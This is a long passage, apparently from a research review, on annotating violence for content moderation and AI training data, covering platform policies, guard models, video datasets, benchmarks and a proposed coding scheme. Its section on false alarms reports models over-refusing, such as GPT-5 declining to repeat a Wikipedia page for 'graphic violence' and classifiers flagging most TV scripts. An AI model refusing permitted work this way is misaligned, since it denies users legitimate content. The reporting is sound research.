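Platforms often have only a clip, a caption and any explanation from the uploader to judge, and rarely a whole film. Their rules on graphic violence therefore depend heavily on purpose. YouTube, for example, can allow footage it would otherwise remove if the context is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, and it expects uploaders to supply that context. Meta allows some graphic footage that people share to condemn violence or raise awareness of it, often behind a warning screen.

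Suppose a reporter and an admirer of the attacker both post the same ten seconds of a man being beaten. Under the television schemes, both clips would get the same codes, because the attacker, the victim and the injuries are the same. A moderator may allow the reporter's post and remove the admirer's because they posted the clip for different reasons. Gerbner and his successors never had to consider a poster's motive, because they studied programmes that networks had bought.

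Such exceptions also cause a problem for anyone who uses moderation decisions as training data. A kitten video that contains no violence and a massacre documentary that has a good reason to show it can both be labelled "allowed". A model trained only on the final labels can't learn from them that the documentary was an exception.

*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's creator, prepares such data. A general-purpose model first writes a one-paragraph description of each video. Trained annotators then correct it, adding missing people, objects, actions, backgrounds and on-screen text. If the video breaks a rule, they also explain why and choose the title of the policy it violates. ByteDance uses the resulting descriptions to train a model that has replaced more than 1,000 separate classifiers.

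A written description can contain far more detail than a category. An annotator can write that a man hits a burglar who has threatened his children, which shows a moderator why the system flagged the video. But the list of things to correct does not include motive or consequences, so some descriptions may omit them. Someone searching for violence in self-defence could therefore miss videos whose annotators did not mention it. Annotators who start from a model's draft may also be less likely to notice what it left out.

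Yang and colleagues built a test set of 17,210 videos, about two-thirds of which break a rule. Violence is one of its five domains, alongside sexual abuse, mental health, regulated activities and integrity. They had a model divide each human-corrected description into events, and labelled the events that explain the violation, such as three men riding on a single motorcycle. These events are similar in size to the American study's violent interactions, and they show which part of a video caused the decision. A video that stays up because of an exception has no violation to explain, so the dataset does not label the reason for the exception.

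### Violence in harm classifiers

OpenAI's "violence" and "violence/graphic" categories describe content, but several of its other text categories cover what someone is doing with the words. OpenAI has separate categories for harassment that includes threats, hateful threats against a group, and advice on violent crime. A threat to kill a neighbour and a murder in a novel can therefore get different labels, even though both describe a killing. The categories do not distinguish a heroic killing in the novel from a cruel one.

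MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, has a hazard taxonomy for judging chatbots' answers. An answer falls under "violent crimes" if it helps people commit such crimes, or encourages or endorses them. A chatbot can therefore write a gory battle scene without breaking this rule, but breaks it by telling a user how to hurt someone, even in polite language that describes no bloodshed. Because lawful self-defence is not a crime, the category also implies a judgement about whether violence is justified.

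Guard models are harm classifiers that developers run alongside a chatbot to check its inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, classifies text and images using categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy. Google's ShieldGemma 2, released the same year, classifies images and has a policy against shocking or gratuitous violence, such as extreme injury or the moment of death. The two models can classify the same picture differently and both be correct. For example, a news photograph of a mutilated body may violate Google's policy even though it doesn't encourage a crime. A terrorist group's recruitment poster may encourage a crime but fall outside Google's policy because it shows no blood.

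Judging whether violence is "gratuitous" requires context, because it depends on whether the violence has a purpose. A classifier usually gets the image without the story. It also returns one score for the whole policy, so a developer cannot tell whether the score reflects the blood or the lack of purpose.

Some newer guard models have no fixed definition of violence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the developer writes. That policy could be the high-risk rule from the National Television Violence Study. The labels would then reflect as much context as the policy does, but checking whether the model applies the rule correctly would still require examples that people have labelled by that rule.

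### Two definitions in one older dataset

Earlier systems for detecting violence in video needed labels that a computcould learn from images and sound. The Violent Scenes Dataset (VSD), which researchers used in a series of public competitions from 2011, consists mostly of Hollywood films. Its annotators marked the start and end of each violent segment. They also marked blood, fights, fire, guns, knives and similar weapons, car chases and gore in the images, and gunshots, explosions and screams on the soundtrack.

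At first, the organisers defined violence as physical violence or an accident that results in human injury or pain. A car crash counts if it hurts someone. The officer's shot in the invented robbery is a doubtful case, because the robber seems barely hurt. An annotator who applied the definition strictly could leave it out, and the dataset would then miss the sanitised violence that most concerned the American researchers.

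The organisers later added a second definition, which covers scenes one would not let an eight-year-old see because they contain physical violence. This is a policy label, and annotators have to imagine a child and a protective adult to apply it. Unlike the first definition, it lets them take tone into account, but they do not record how they did so. If an annotator leaves out a comic fight, nobody can tell whether the reason was the humour or the lack of injury.

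XD-Violence, from 2020, is much larger, with 4,754 videos totalling 217 hours. They come from films, sport, news, surveillance cameras and other sources. The dataset uses six classes instead of a general definition of violence: abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shooting. Training videos are labelled only as a whole, while test videos are also labelled with when the violence occurs. Car accidents and unintended explosions would generally not count as violence in the American study.

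These labels suited surveillance, where a security guard watching fifty screens needs to know that a fight has started and can find out later who provoked whom. They cause problems when someone uses them to decide which films are harmful to children, because a boxing match, a bar fight and a hostage rescue can all be labeled "fighting".

### Child safety in AI-generated videos

Newer datasets, such as PolicyShiftGuard and HarmVideoBench, are more varied. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CAVSR, a dataset for AI-generated videos, in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*. Its labels describe how a video might affect a child aged about three to six.

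Four researchers collected the videos by hand from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. They looked for videos with a visible AI mark or an AI-related tag, and also a tag such as "children" or "early education". They removed 25 of the 650 candidates: five duplicates, twelve that were not AI-generated and eight with technical problems. That should leave 625, but the dataset has 605, and the paper does not account for the other 20.

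This method probably misses some of the most worrying material, because a person who wants to pass off a disturbing AI-generated cartoon as an ordinary one has no reason to tag it as AI. The results therefore reflect the faults of openly labelled videos better than the full range of what a small child might see.

Three experts in child education developed the labels by watching examples and discussing them over several rounds. They settled on six broad categories and 26 detailed labels, and a video can have several labels. Common labels include "distorted biological appearance" and "body cognition error", for videos in which people or animals have the wrong shape. "Dangerous behavior imitation", "missing safety cues" and "logical paradoxes and confusion" are also fairly common. Labels for discrimination and cybersecurity are rare.

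After training, three annotators labelled all the videos independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. With 26 labels and 605 videos, each annotator made 15,730 yes-or-no decisions. The paper does not report how often they agreed before the discussion, so readers cannot tell which labels were hard to agree on. This matters most for the rare labels, where one or two disputed videos can change the result considerably.

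Reaching consensus through discussion can correct mistakes that a majority vote would keep, such as when only one annotator noticed a brief image. But a confident annotator can also persuade two hesitant ones. Mi and colleagues could have checked for this as the Cultural Indicators team did, by having a second group label part of the dataset and comparing the results.

The labels also combine description with a judgment about risk, which the television studies kept separate. An American coder recorded that a character used a kitchen knife and that nobody was hurt, and the researchers decided later whether this was risky. A CAVSR annotator who enters "dangerous behavior imitation" judges both that something dangerous happens and that a child might copy it. If later research showed that four-year-olds do not copy talking animals, the American researchers could recalculate their results from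 the existing codes, but the CAVSR team would have to watch the videos again.

But some of its labels cover problems that scarcely existed when the television schemes were written. One video in the paper shows a two-headed cat that looks partly human. Another shows an impossible hybrid creature among people in a realistic scene, which a child might mistake for a real animal. The American study's code for realism would put the second video under "fantasy", although it is worrying because it looks realistic. The label "missing safety cues" is also unusual, because annotators must notice something that the video leaves out.

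### The features side by side

The table compares these systems with the main features from the National Television Violence Study. R means people record the feature separately. I means a rule, definition or published decision takes the feature into account, but people don't record it separately. A dash means neither. The last three rows are features that were not in the study.

| Feature | Kijkwijzer (2004 form) | BBFC | Platform exceptions | OpenAI | MLCommons | VSD | XD-Violence | CAVSR |
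|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker good or bad | R | I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kind of victim | R | I | – | I | I | – | – | – |
| Reason for the act | – | I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Justification | I | – | – | – | I | – | – | – |
| Weapon or means | R | I | – | I | I | R | I | – |
| Amount or duration | – | I | – | – | – | R | R | – |
| Victim's pain | R | I | – | – | – | I | – | – |
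| Depicted harm | R | I | – | I | – | I | – | – |
| Likely harm in real life | – | I | – | – | – | – | – | I |
| Reward or punishment | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blood and gore | R | R | – | R | – | R | – | – |
| Humour | R | I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anti-violence theme | – | I | I | – | – | – | – | – |
| Long-term consequences | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Realism | R | I | I | – | – | – | – | I |
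| Setting familiar to children | R | I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Purpose of the person posting or asking | – | – | I | I | I | – | – | – |
| Missing safety information | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | R |

Some entries are debatable. The CAVSR column covers the ten labels the paper discusses by name, and the Kijkwijzer column would differ if it were based on a later form. ByteDance's descriptions have no column because annotators can mention any of these features but do not have to.

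Outside the two rating bodies, the only television features that any system records separately are weapons, the amount of violence, and blood and gore. All of these can be seen or heard as they happen. No system in the table separately records the attacker's reason, whether the story justifies the act, or what happens to the attacker afterwards.

The American reliability tests do not support the objection that such judgements are too subjective to label, at least for justification. A photograph or a short clip may not show why someone was violent, which is a good reason to leave motive out of an image classifier. But this does not explain why motive is missing from VSD, whose annotators had whole films to work from.

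The entries marked I show a different kind of gap. Humour clearly affects the BBFC's decisions, but a dataset made from its age ratings and warnings would not record it. A model trained on that dataset would have to infer why *The Suicide Squad* got a lower age rating than *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood*. The board's staff explained the reason in their guide, so recording it as data would take them little extra work.

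The last three rows would be useful additions to any revival of the television schemes. A frightening scene in a child's bedroom differs from the same scene on a pirate ship, and a clip posted to celebrate a beating differs from one posted to report it. However, the systems that consider the poster's purpose record almost nothing about the characters. The Dutch form records the most about the characters, but it was written for productions whose makers were known.

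## Tests of AI models that judge violence in context

Missing labels do not prove that models ignore context. A general-purpose model may have learned elsewhere that a pie fight is a joke, even if no dataset of harmful videos has labels for humour. To find out whether models use context, researchers have to test them on violence whose meaning depends on the surrounding story. Early studies used film scripts, which contain whole stories and are easy for a computer to process.

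### Predicting violence from film dialogue

Martinez, Somandepalli and colleagues (2019), in *Violence Rating Prediction from Movie Scripts*, tried to predict how violent a film is from what its characters say. They matched 732 Hollywood scripts with violence ratings from Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises parents. Its trained reviewers score violence from 0 to 5, and the researchers grouped these scores as low (0–2), medium (3) and high (4–5). They deleted the scene descriptions, so the model had no direct record of what anyone did. It used the words of the dialogue, measures of positive and negative feeling, counts of abusive words, and the film's main genre.

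Studies of this kind usually report an F1 score, which combines precision ($P$, the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall ($R$, the share of the true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The best model scored 60.4 out of 100. Answering "high" for every film would score about 19, and a classifier that used only one existing list of offensive phrases did no better. Dialogue therefore helps predict how violent a film is, but swearing alone is a poor predictor.

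The best model used only the last third of each script. Using the first third instead lowered its score by 6.7 points, probably because filmmakers save much of the violence for the climax. The lines that most influenced the model were often about killing and death, but one was about sport.

Zhang, Shafaei and colleagues (2021), in *From None to Severe*, used the dialogue of about 4,900 films to predict the severity of their violence. IMDb users supplied the labels by voting on whether a film's violence is absent, mild, moderate or severe. The model's macro F1 for violence was 55.9, which is not directly comparable with 60.4 because the films, labels and number of categories differ. In a separate test on the same films, it scored 55.3 and the best earlier model scored 53.0. The researchers note that some violent scenes have no distinctive dialogue, so a model that reads only speech will miss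 them.

In both studies, the label was one number for a whole film. In *Victim or Perpetrator?*, Martinez, Somandepalli and colleagues (2020) came closer to the television schemes by trying to identify who hurts whom in 912 scripts. A classifier with a macro F1 of 61 first picked out lines from violent parts of a film. A program then used grammar to assign roles. In "I hit you", for example, the speaker is the perpetrator and the listener is the victim, while someone who says "they attacked her" is only a narrator. Women were more often victims and men more often perpetrators, as earlier studies with human coders had found.

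That match is weak evidence that the program gave individual characters the right roles, because the paper reports no comparison with roles assigned by people. The classifier judged each line from roughly 500 surrounding lines, and the paper describes no check that the verb itself is violent. The program could therefore label a character who says "I thank you" during a long gunfight as a perpetrator. It would also miss any killer who never speaks.

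General-purpose models have largely replaced these classifiers because they can process text, images and sometimes sound without special training. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*, found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 detected sensitive text, images and videos better than existing moderation tools. Researchers now also test such models on film dialogue. *CineSubBench* (2026), a set of tests based on film subtitles, includes each film's age ratings from ten national systems.

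### Three levels of question about harmful videos

*HarmVideoBench* tests seeing violence separately from understanding it. It asks three multiple-choice questions about each of its 1,379 videos, one at each of three levels. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by four trained annotators. Random guessing would score about 25%.

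| Level | Example of what the question requires | Best model | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable evidence | Noticing an assault or a slogan on screen | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| Meaning within the clip | Working out that the narration mocks a victim or glorifies violence | 84.6 | 97.5 |
| Reasoning beyond the clip | Knowing that an ordinary-looking gesture is hateful in one community | 65.8 | 96.2 |

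All 19 general-purpose models did worse at each successive level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored within three points of Gemini at every level. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

Most of the television features belong to the middle level, because coders judged tone, motive and justification from the programme itself. The third level mainly tests knowledge of culture, history and likely consequences, which the television schemes did not record. A model could therefore score low on the third level and still be good at coding justification. But when a clip leaves out the reason for a shooting, a question about motive also belongs to the third level.

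Only 330 of the videos are mainly about violence or abuse. The others concern hate, misinformation, sexual exploitation, dangerous acts and bullying. The main scores combine all six themes, so it is unclear how well any model performed on the violent videos.

The annotators who took the test probably scored higher than other people would, because they knew the rules behind it and had already agreed on the questions. A model drafted 5,344 questions, two people reviewed each one, and the researchers kept only the 4,137 on which the annotators could agree. This filtering gives the test clear answers but removes many of the cases where people read the context differently.

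The models may also have had less information. According to the main text, each model received 12 still frames and a transcript for each video. The average video lasts 92 seconds, so a punch can easily fall between two frames. An appendix lists video and sound as the input for Gemini and the other closed models, so it isn't clear how far this limit applied to them.

Every video in the test is harmful, which is the most serious limit for anyone interested in context. A model that treats all fights as harmful loses no points for it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding difficult harmless videos, such as documentaries about hate speech. Without them, the benchmark can test whether a model understands why a harmful video is harmful, but not whether it recognises when context makes a violent video acceptable.

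### How much came from ordinary training

The researchers also built a method called Boundary-Constrained Reasoning (BCR) and report that it raised a small model's average from 61.7 to 84.4 per cent. Most of that gain came from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

| Version of the small model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Observable evidence | Within the clip | Beyond the clip | Average |
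|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Reasons at length before answering | 91.2 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 76.7 |
| Standard, after fine-tuning | 93.5 | 83.0 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| Standard, after fine-tuning and with BCR | 96.7 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 84.4 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 18.8 of the 22.7 points and BCR for the other 3.9. The starting score was also low, since the version that reasons at length scored 76.7 without training on the benchmark.

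BCR first predicts whether a question needs knowledge from outside the video. If it does, the system retrieves three relevant notes from a store of 3,316. It then works out what the clip itself shows and means before choosing an answer.

The researchers also classified a sample of mistakes. For the fine-tuned model without BCR, about a third came from leaving out necessary context. Another 28 per cent were "unsupported harm leaps", in which the model inferred a harm that the evidence did not justify. A model that makes this mistake would presumably also flag harmless videos as harmful, but the benchmark cannot measure that.

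### Finding violent clips for a security operator

In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) had models decide whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips from the XD-Violence test set. The set included harmless clips, and 499 of the clips carry a violent label such as "fighting" or "riot".

Three of the four main conditions used the same tools to describe the pictures, detect objects, identify sounds and transcribe speech, and the same language model to make the decision from their output. These conditions differed only in how the language model received that output. In the fourth condition, a single model received the frames and soundtrack directly.

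| Condition | What the deciding model receives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The frames and soundtrack | 96.8 |
| Flat text | Every observation in order of time, in one prompt | 96.7 |
| Graph | Linked observations that it searches with tools | 93.5 |
| Messages | Reports from separate agents for picture, sound and speech | 93.0 |

Answering "yes" for every clip would score about 77. The small difference between the first two conditions could easily be due to chance, but the graph and messages conditions both did clearly worse than flat text. Flat text also scored highest when the researchers repeated the three text conditions with a larger language model.

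The graph system missed 27 violent clips that the flat-text system caught, although in 23 of them it had retrieved at least some of the evidence that the flat-text system cited. Sometimes it stopped searching before it reached the incident. Eight of its false alarms came from mistaken object detections. A search for "gun", for instance, returned the supposed guns without the surrounding descriptions that made them implausible. The flat-text system read everything in order, which kept each observation in context.

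Changing the written definition also changed the results, much as it does for human coders. One tool labelled 715 lines of speech as threats when its definition included giving orders, and many of them were ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129.

The researchers also had two people review a sample of clips, mark when each incident happened and record the evidence they had used. One relied on sound or speech for 86 per cent of the clips that needed review, and the other for 94 per cent. Information about sounds such as gunshots and screams also helped the models slightly, raising the flat-text score by 1.2 points on clips with a useful soundtrack. Annotators who label still frames would miss the sound and speech that both reviewers used.

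This human reference covers only 120 clips, five of them from the abuse class. The two people who judged them had only 30 clips in common, and one of the two was an author who knew the study's design. They gave the same answer on 29 of those 30, including "unsure" for a dead whale that explodes as someone cuts it open. Most of the clips were clear-cut, so this close agreement is weak evidence about borderline cases.

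For questions of context, the instructions matter more than the sample size. The researchers told both the people and the models to judge film clips as if they were real footage. Apart from a few distinctions, such as treating sport played by its rules as harmless, a staged fight should get the same answer as a real one. This makes sense for a security camera, but it means that a score of 96.8 shows how well a model finds violence and doesn't show whether it can distinguish the violence in *Schindler's List* from the violence in *The Expendables*.

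### False alarms on fiction, news and history

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran 81 real television scripts through OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2023. The classifier flagged 69 per cent of them, often for violence. It flagged half the scripts from shows rated TV-PG, which many parents let children watch, and 71 per cent of those from shows rated TV-14. OpenAI's minimum age for users was 13.

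The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of episodes. The classifier flagged 18.6 per cent of the GPT-3.5 scripts and 17.2 per cent of the GPT-4 scripts. The models may have written tamer scenes than the professional writers did, or the real scripts may have been longer and given the classifier more to flag.

Some of the flags were correct, since a script in which someone is murdered does depict violence. The problem was that ChatGPT at the time hid some flagged answers behind a red notice. Broadcasters' age ratings classed many of the same stories as suitable for teenagers.

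Factual writing causes fewer problems. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. The systems' average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

Some of the remaining refusals look arbitrary. GPT-5 repeated Wikipedia's pages on capital punishment in general and in the United States, but refused to repeat the page on capital punishment in Indonesia because of "graphic descriptions of violence". Many refusals had nothing to do with harm, though. In its first run, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of 166 refusals.

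Images out of context cause similar errors. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 50 posts on the social network Bluesky that carried a warning label but that most annotators thought were safe. The posts included film stills labelled as graphic and body art that resembled self-harm. Some were replies, which the annotators judged without seeing the conversation, so Bluesky's labels on those posts may have been right.

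*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) suggests that writing a better rule may not prevent false alarms, because models do not always follow the rule they are given. Under one of the paper's rules, content is unsafe only if it gives usable details of a harmful procedure, but some models blocked requests that merely mentioned such a procedure. The paper presents these as examples of errors, so they don't show how often models make this mistake.

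*BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation tool, grades violent text by severity, and the grades depend partly on context. Non-graphic journalism and statistics about violence rank low. Fiction and accounts of personal experience that are not extremely graphic and do not glorify violence rank higher. Praise for violence and descriptions of extreme violence both rank at the top, so an anti-war novel with a horrifying battle scene could get the same grade as a post celebrating a massacre.

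### Language models as coders

If models could apply a television coding scheme, researchers could collect context labels far more cheaply. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on coding tasks that require interpretation. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99 per cent of the time, and several of the top models could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

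Those reference labels came from three other models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. An item entered the test only if all three gave it the same label, which Haman then checked. The test therefore leaves out items on which the strongest models disagreed, which are probably the hardest to interpret. Some small models did badly even on the remaining items. Llama 3.2 3B agreed with only 4 per cent of the labels for the harder sarcastic posts. A model that takes sarcasm literally would be of little use for recording whether a threat is a joke.

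Comparisons with human coders give less impressive results. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tests models on news frames, the angles from which journalists present an issue. People scored about 0.6 in their first round on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Claude scored slightly higher, and open models scored between 0.45 and 0.52. The open models also marked many frames that were not there. If a model made the same error with justified violence, a study using it would overestimate how much violence television presents as justified.

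In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) examined how much a model's coding of a video depends on the input format. They gave six open models the same coding instructions but varied whether the input was a transcript with any on-screen text or the video itself. They used 603 German-language news videos from TikTok, 400 videos that human annotators had coded for hate, and 650 sitcom clips coded for sarcasm.

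Macro F1 on seven features of the news videos, including whether a story focuses on conflict, ranged from 70 to 77 with video and from 52 to 80 with text. Three models did better with text and three with video. Giving a model both rarely produced better results than giving it whichever worked better alone. Removing the sound could make a model much worse at recognising hate or sarcasm. Two of the models could transcribe English speech but rarely detected music, so they would be poorly suited to answering the UCLA group's question about whether music glorifies a fight.

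Models that scored well on individual videos could still misjudge how common a feature was overall. Even when Pipal and colleagues chose the practical input with the highest F1 for each model, 45 per cent of these estimates differed from the human coders' figure by more than ten percentage points.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 violent scenes contain humour. A model finds 180 of them but wrongly reports humour in 120 of the other 800. It labels 86 per cent of the scenes correctly but reports humour in 30 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. The main results of the television studies were percentages of this kind, so anyone using a model to repeat those studies would need to check its totals as well as its individual labels.

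### Do context labels improve a classifier?

The direct test would be to train or evaluate the same harm classifier with and without the television context features, such as motive, justification, pain and punishment. No published study appears to do this. The nearest experiments add other kinds of context.

Shafaei, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Rating for Parents*, predicted American age ratings from the dialogue of about 7,000 films. Their main measure was weighted F1, which gives common ratings more weight. The model scored 75.8 from dialogue alone, 76.8 with genre added, 77.7 with a measure of emotion added, and 78.0 with both. The total gain of 2.2 points corresponds to about 15 films in a test set of about 700. Genre made a similarly small difference for Martinez and colleagues, whose violence classifier lost one point without it, a loss that could be due to chance.

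Neither result is much evidence about the television features. Genre describes a whole film, so knowing that a film is a western doesn't show whether a particular shooting is self-defence. The emotion measure counted words associated with feelings such as fear and disgust in dialogue the model already had, so it added no human judgement about any scene.

BCR comes closer because its notes include people's explanations of the context of other videos. Without the notes, its score on questions that go beyond the clip fell from 70.1 to 66.8. If the researchers used only the 276 videos set aside for testing, that drop is about nine questions. The notes also came from the benchmark's training videos, so they may help less with unfamiliar material.

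Adding information can also make a model perform worse. On a separate set of 151 clips, Mokhtari and colleagues added a timeline and a summary of related events to the flat text, and F1 fell from 94.6 to 92.6. Both additions came from observations the model already had, whereas a human code for motive might add new information. But a strong model may already infer the motive from the video, so the code would add little. A small classifier that sees only a single frame could benefit more.

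## Designing a context-sensitive annotation scheme for AI data

Nobody has yet tested a complete scheme that combines the context features used in television content analysis with the labels AI developers need. Researchers have tested many of the parts separately, including units of analysis, context codes and agreement checks. Other parts, such as fields for chatbot conversations, would be new.

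### From an idea to a measurement

A team that wants to label violent content has to decide what it means by violence before it writes instructions for annotators. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers often skip this decision. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "violence".
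- The systematized concept is an explicit definition that lists the observable signs of the concept and explains how to combine them.
- The measurement instruments are the practical tools, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the labels and scores that result.

Gerbner and CBS argued over Bugs Bunny because they disagreed about the systematized concept, the definition of violence itself. When one coder divides a fight into two acts and another divides the same fight into three, the problem is with the instrument. Better training can help coders divide fights consistently, but it could not have resolved a dispute over the definition.

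Keeping the levels apart also lets people with no technical knowledge criticise the definition. In one example from Wallach and colleagues, a team measures text that demeans social groups. Disabled people might tell the team that it has overlooked a common pattern, calling them "inspirational". Annotators would never have found this omission by applying the original list of patterns, however carefully they did so.

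The paper lists seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. For example, convergent validity means that results resemble those from another trusted instrument, and discriminant validity means that they differ from measurements of something else. A violence scheme would lack discriminant validity if its severity codes mostly followed the amount of swearing. The paper argues for an approach but does not test whether teams that use it produce better labels.

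### Violence as a concept spec

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, offer a standard form for the systematized concept, which they call a concept spec. It consists of patterns, each with four parts:

$$P_i = \langle T, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{Z}, \Theta \rangle$$

A pattern includes a sentence template $T$ with gaps called slots, the definitions $\mathcal{K}$ of key terms, the slots $\mathcal{Z}$ with the values each can take, and the theories $\Theta$ that justify including the pattern. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric describes text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it. The values for [hate expression] include slurs, negative stereotypes and comparisons with animals or disease.

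The National Television Violence Study's concept of a violent interaction fits this form closely. Its template could read: "[Perpetrator] uses or credibly threatens force with [means] against [target] because of [reason]." The [reason] slot would take the study's own values. "Credible threat" would be a key term, and the theories would come from the experiments on viewers.

The study's scene and programme codes fit less well, because a template for one act cannot record the long-term consequences shown in a film. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other structures may suit concepts that have several levels or depend on the actions of both a user and an AI system.

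One paper compares annotation specs that OpenAI's o3 model wrote for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy with specs derived from published research. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, each spent about 15 hours on the evaluation. All three specs for hate-based rhetoric scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. In one of the AI-written specs, the definition of a target group mentioned characteristics that were missing from the slot's values, so annotators would have had nowhere to enter them. The paper leaves open whether a spec improves the annotations people make from it.

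### A record of the robbery

Suppose an annotator receives a one-minute clip of the invented robbery, posted online without the rest of the film. A record of the officer's shot could look like this:

| Level | Field | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Time | 0:41–0:42 | Sound of the shot |
| Act | Perpetrator | Police officer; good | Badge on belt; defends the shopkeeper |
| Act | Target | Robber; bad; armed | Points a gun from 0:12 |
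| Act | Act and means | Fires a handgun once | One shot, gun visible |
| Act | Reason | Protection of life | Robber has punched the shopkeeper and still holds the gun |
| Act | Presented as justified | Yes | Officer appears as a rescuer; nobody objects |
| Act | Pain | None | No cry or grimace |
| Act | Depicted harm | Mild | Robber falls, then gets up without a wound |
| Act | Likely harm | Extreme | Bullet hits him at close range |
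| Act | Perpetrator punished | No | Nobody reproaches or arrests the officer |
| Scene | Humour | Present; officer jokes about the robbery | Remark at 0:47 |
| Scene | Blood or gore | None | None visible |
| Work | Realism | Fiction | Film's title in the corner |
| Work | Long-term consequences | Unclear | Clip ends at 1:00 |
| Work | Anti-violence theme | Unclear | Clip ends at 1:00 |
| Post | Poster's purpose | Unclear | No caption |

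The threat and the punch would each have their own ten act-level entries. For both, "perpetrator punished" would be "yes", because the officer shoots the robber. Coding each act separately avoids repeating the television study's scene code, which made the officer's shot look like punished violence.

"Unclear" must be separate from "none", because an annotator who enters "none" for long-term consequences is claiming to know how the film ends. Lu and colleagues have a similar rule for image-and-text posts. If a decision depends on someone's unobserved intent, identity or audience, annotators mark the case as underdetermined or refer it to an adjudicator. Annotators may enter "unclear" to avoid hard questions, so a team should check how often each person uses it.

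Filling in the evidence column takes extra time, but it lets a second person check a code without guessing what the first person saw. It also makes it easier to see why two annotators disagreed. For example, one may have missed the badge, or both may have seen it and disagreed about whether the officer is good.

### Two policies, one record

Now suppose two companies use this record. A video service for small children adopts a version of the television researchers' high-risk rule:

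$$\text{block} = \text{good} \land \text{justified} \land \text{no pain} \land \text{unpunished}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an act must meet all four conditions, and one such act is enough to block the clip. A film site for teenagers blocks only clips with moderate or extreme gore, or extreme pain.

| | Children's service | Teenagers' site |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Passes: perpetrator is bad | Passes |
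| Punch | Passes: perpetrator is bad | Passes |
| Shot | Meets all four conditions | Passes: no gore, no pain |
| Policy label | Block | Allow |

Both labels are correct, and nobody has to watch the clip again to produce the second one. A dataset should store the name and version of the policy with each label. If the teenagers' site later exempted films with an anti-violence theme from its rule on gore, the right label for bloodier clips with the "unclear" entry would be "needs more information".

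Several AI systems already separate the description of content from the policy decision about it. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps its structured descriptions of social media posts fixed while the policy changes. Its dataset includes 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change label under a new policy. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model describes the content in words and another applies the policy to that description alone.

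A computed label may be stricter than a person's judgement, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with dress codes and pet rules. For 11 of the 12 features they tested, people who had read the rule were less likely to report the feature. Annotators should therefore complete the record before they see any policy. A separate group should then judge a sample of clips directly under each policy. If the formula blocks many clips that this group would allow, the developer should treat the group's judgements as the correct labels and revise the formula.

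### Messages and conversations

A text conversation needs different fields, because the violence it mentions may not have happened and may never happen. Three additional fields would separate many common cases: whether the target is real or fictional, the speaker's attitude to the violence, and what the speaker wants.

| Invented message | Target | Speaker's stance | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
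| A novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a detective shoots a kidnapper | Fictional | Neutral | A depiction |
| A man asks how to hurt his neighbour without leaving marks | Real | Appears to intend it | Instructions |
| A woman writes that her partner hit her and asks where she can go | Real: herself | Reports it | Help |
| Someone texts a flatmate, "Touch my leftovers and you're dead" | Real | Probably joking | Nothing clear |

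Some television fields would be misleading here. Nobody in the second message has been hurt, so coding pain and depicted harm as "none" would make the message look milder than the novelist's request. The field for likely harm is still useful if it means the injury that would follow if the man carried out his plan.

Justification also means something different in a message. Television coders could rely on the plot, but a message contains only the speaker's account, and the man may insist that his neighbour deserves the violence. The field should record whether the speaker presents the violence as justified, without treating that claim as true. The scheme should drop the character labels "good" and "bad", since an annotator cannot judge a stranger's character from a few lines. Rewards and punishments rarely apply unless the message tells a story.

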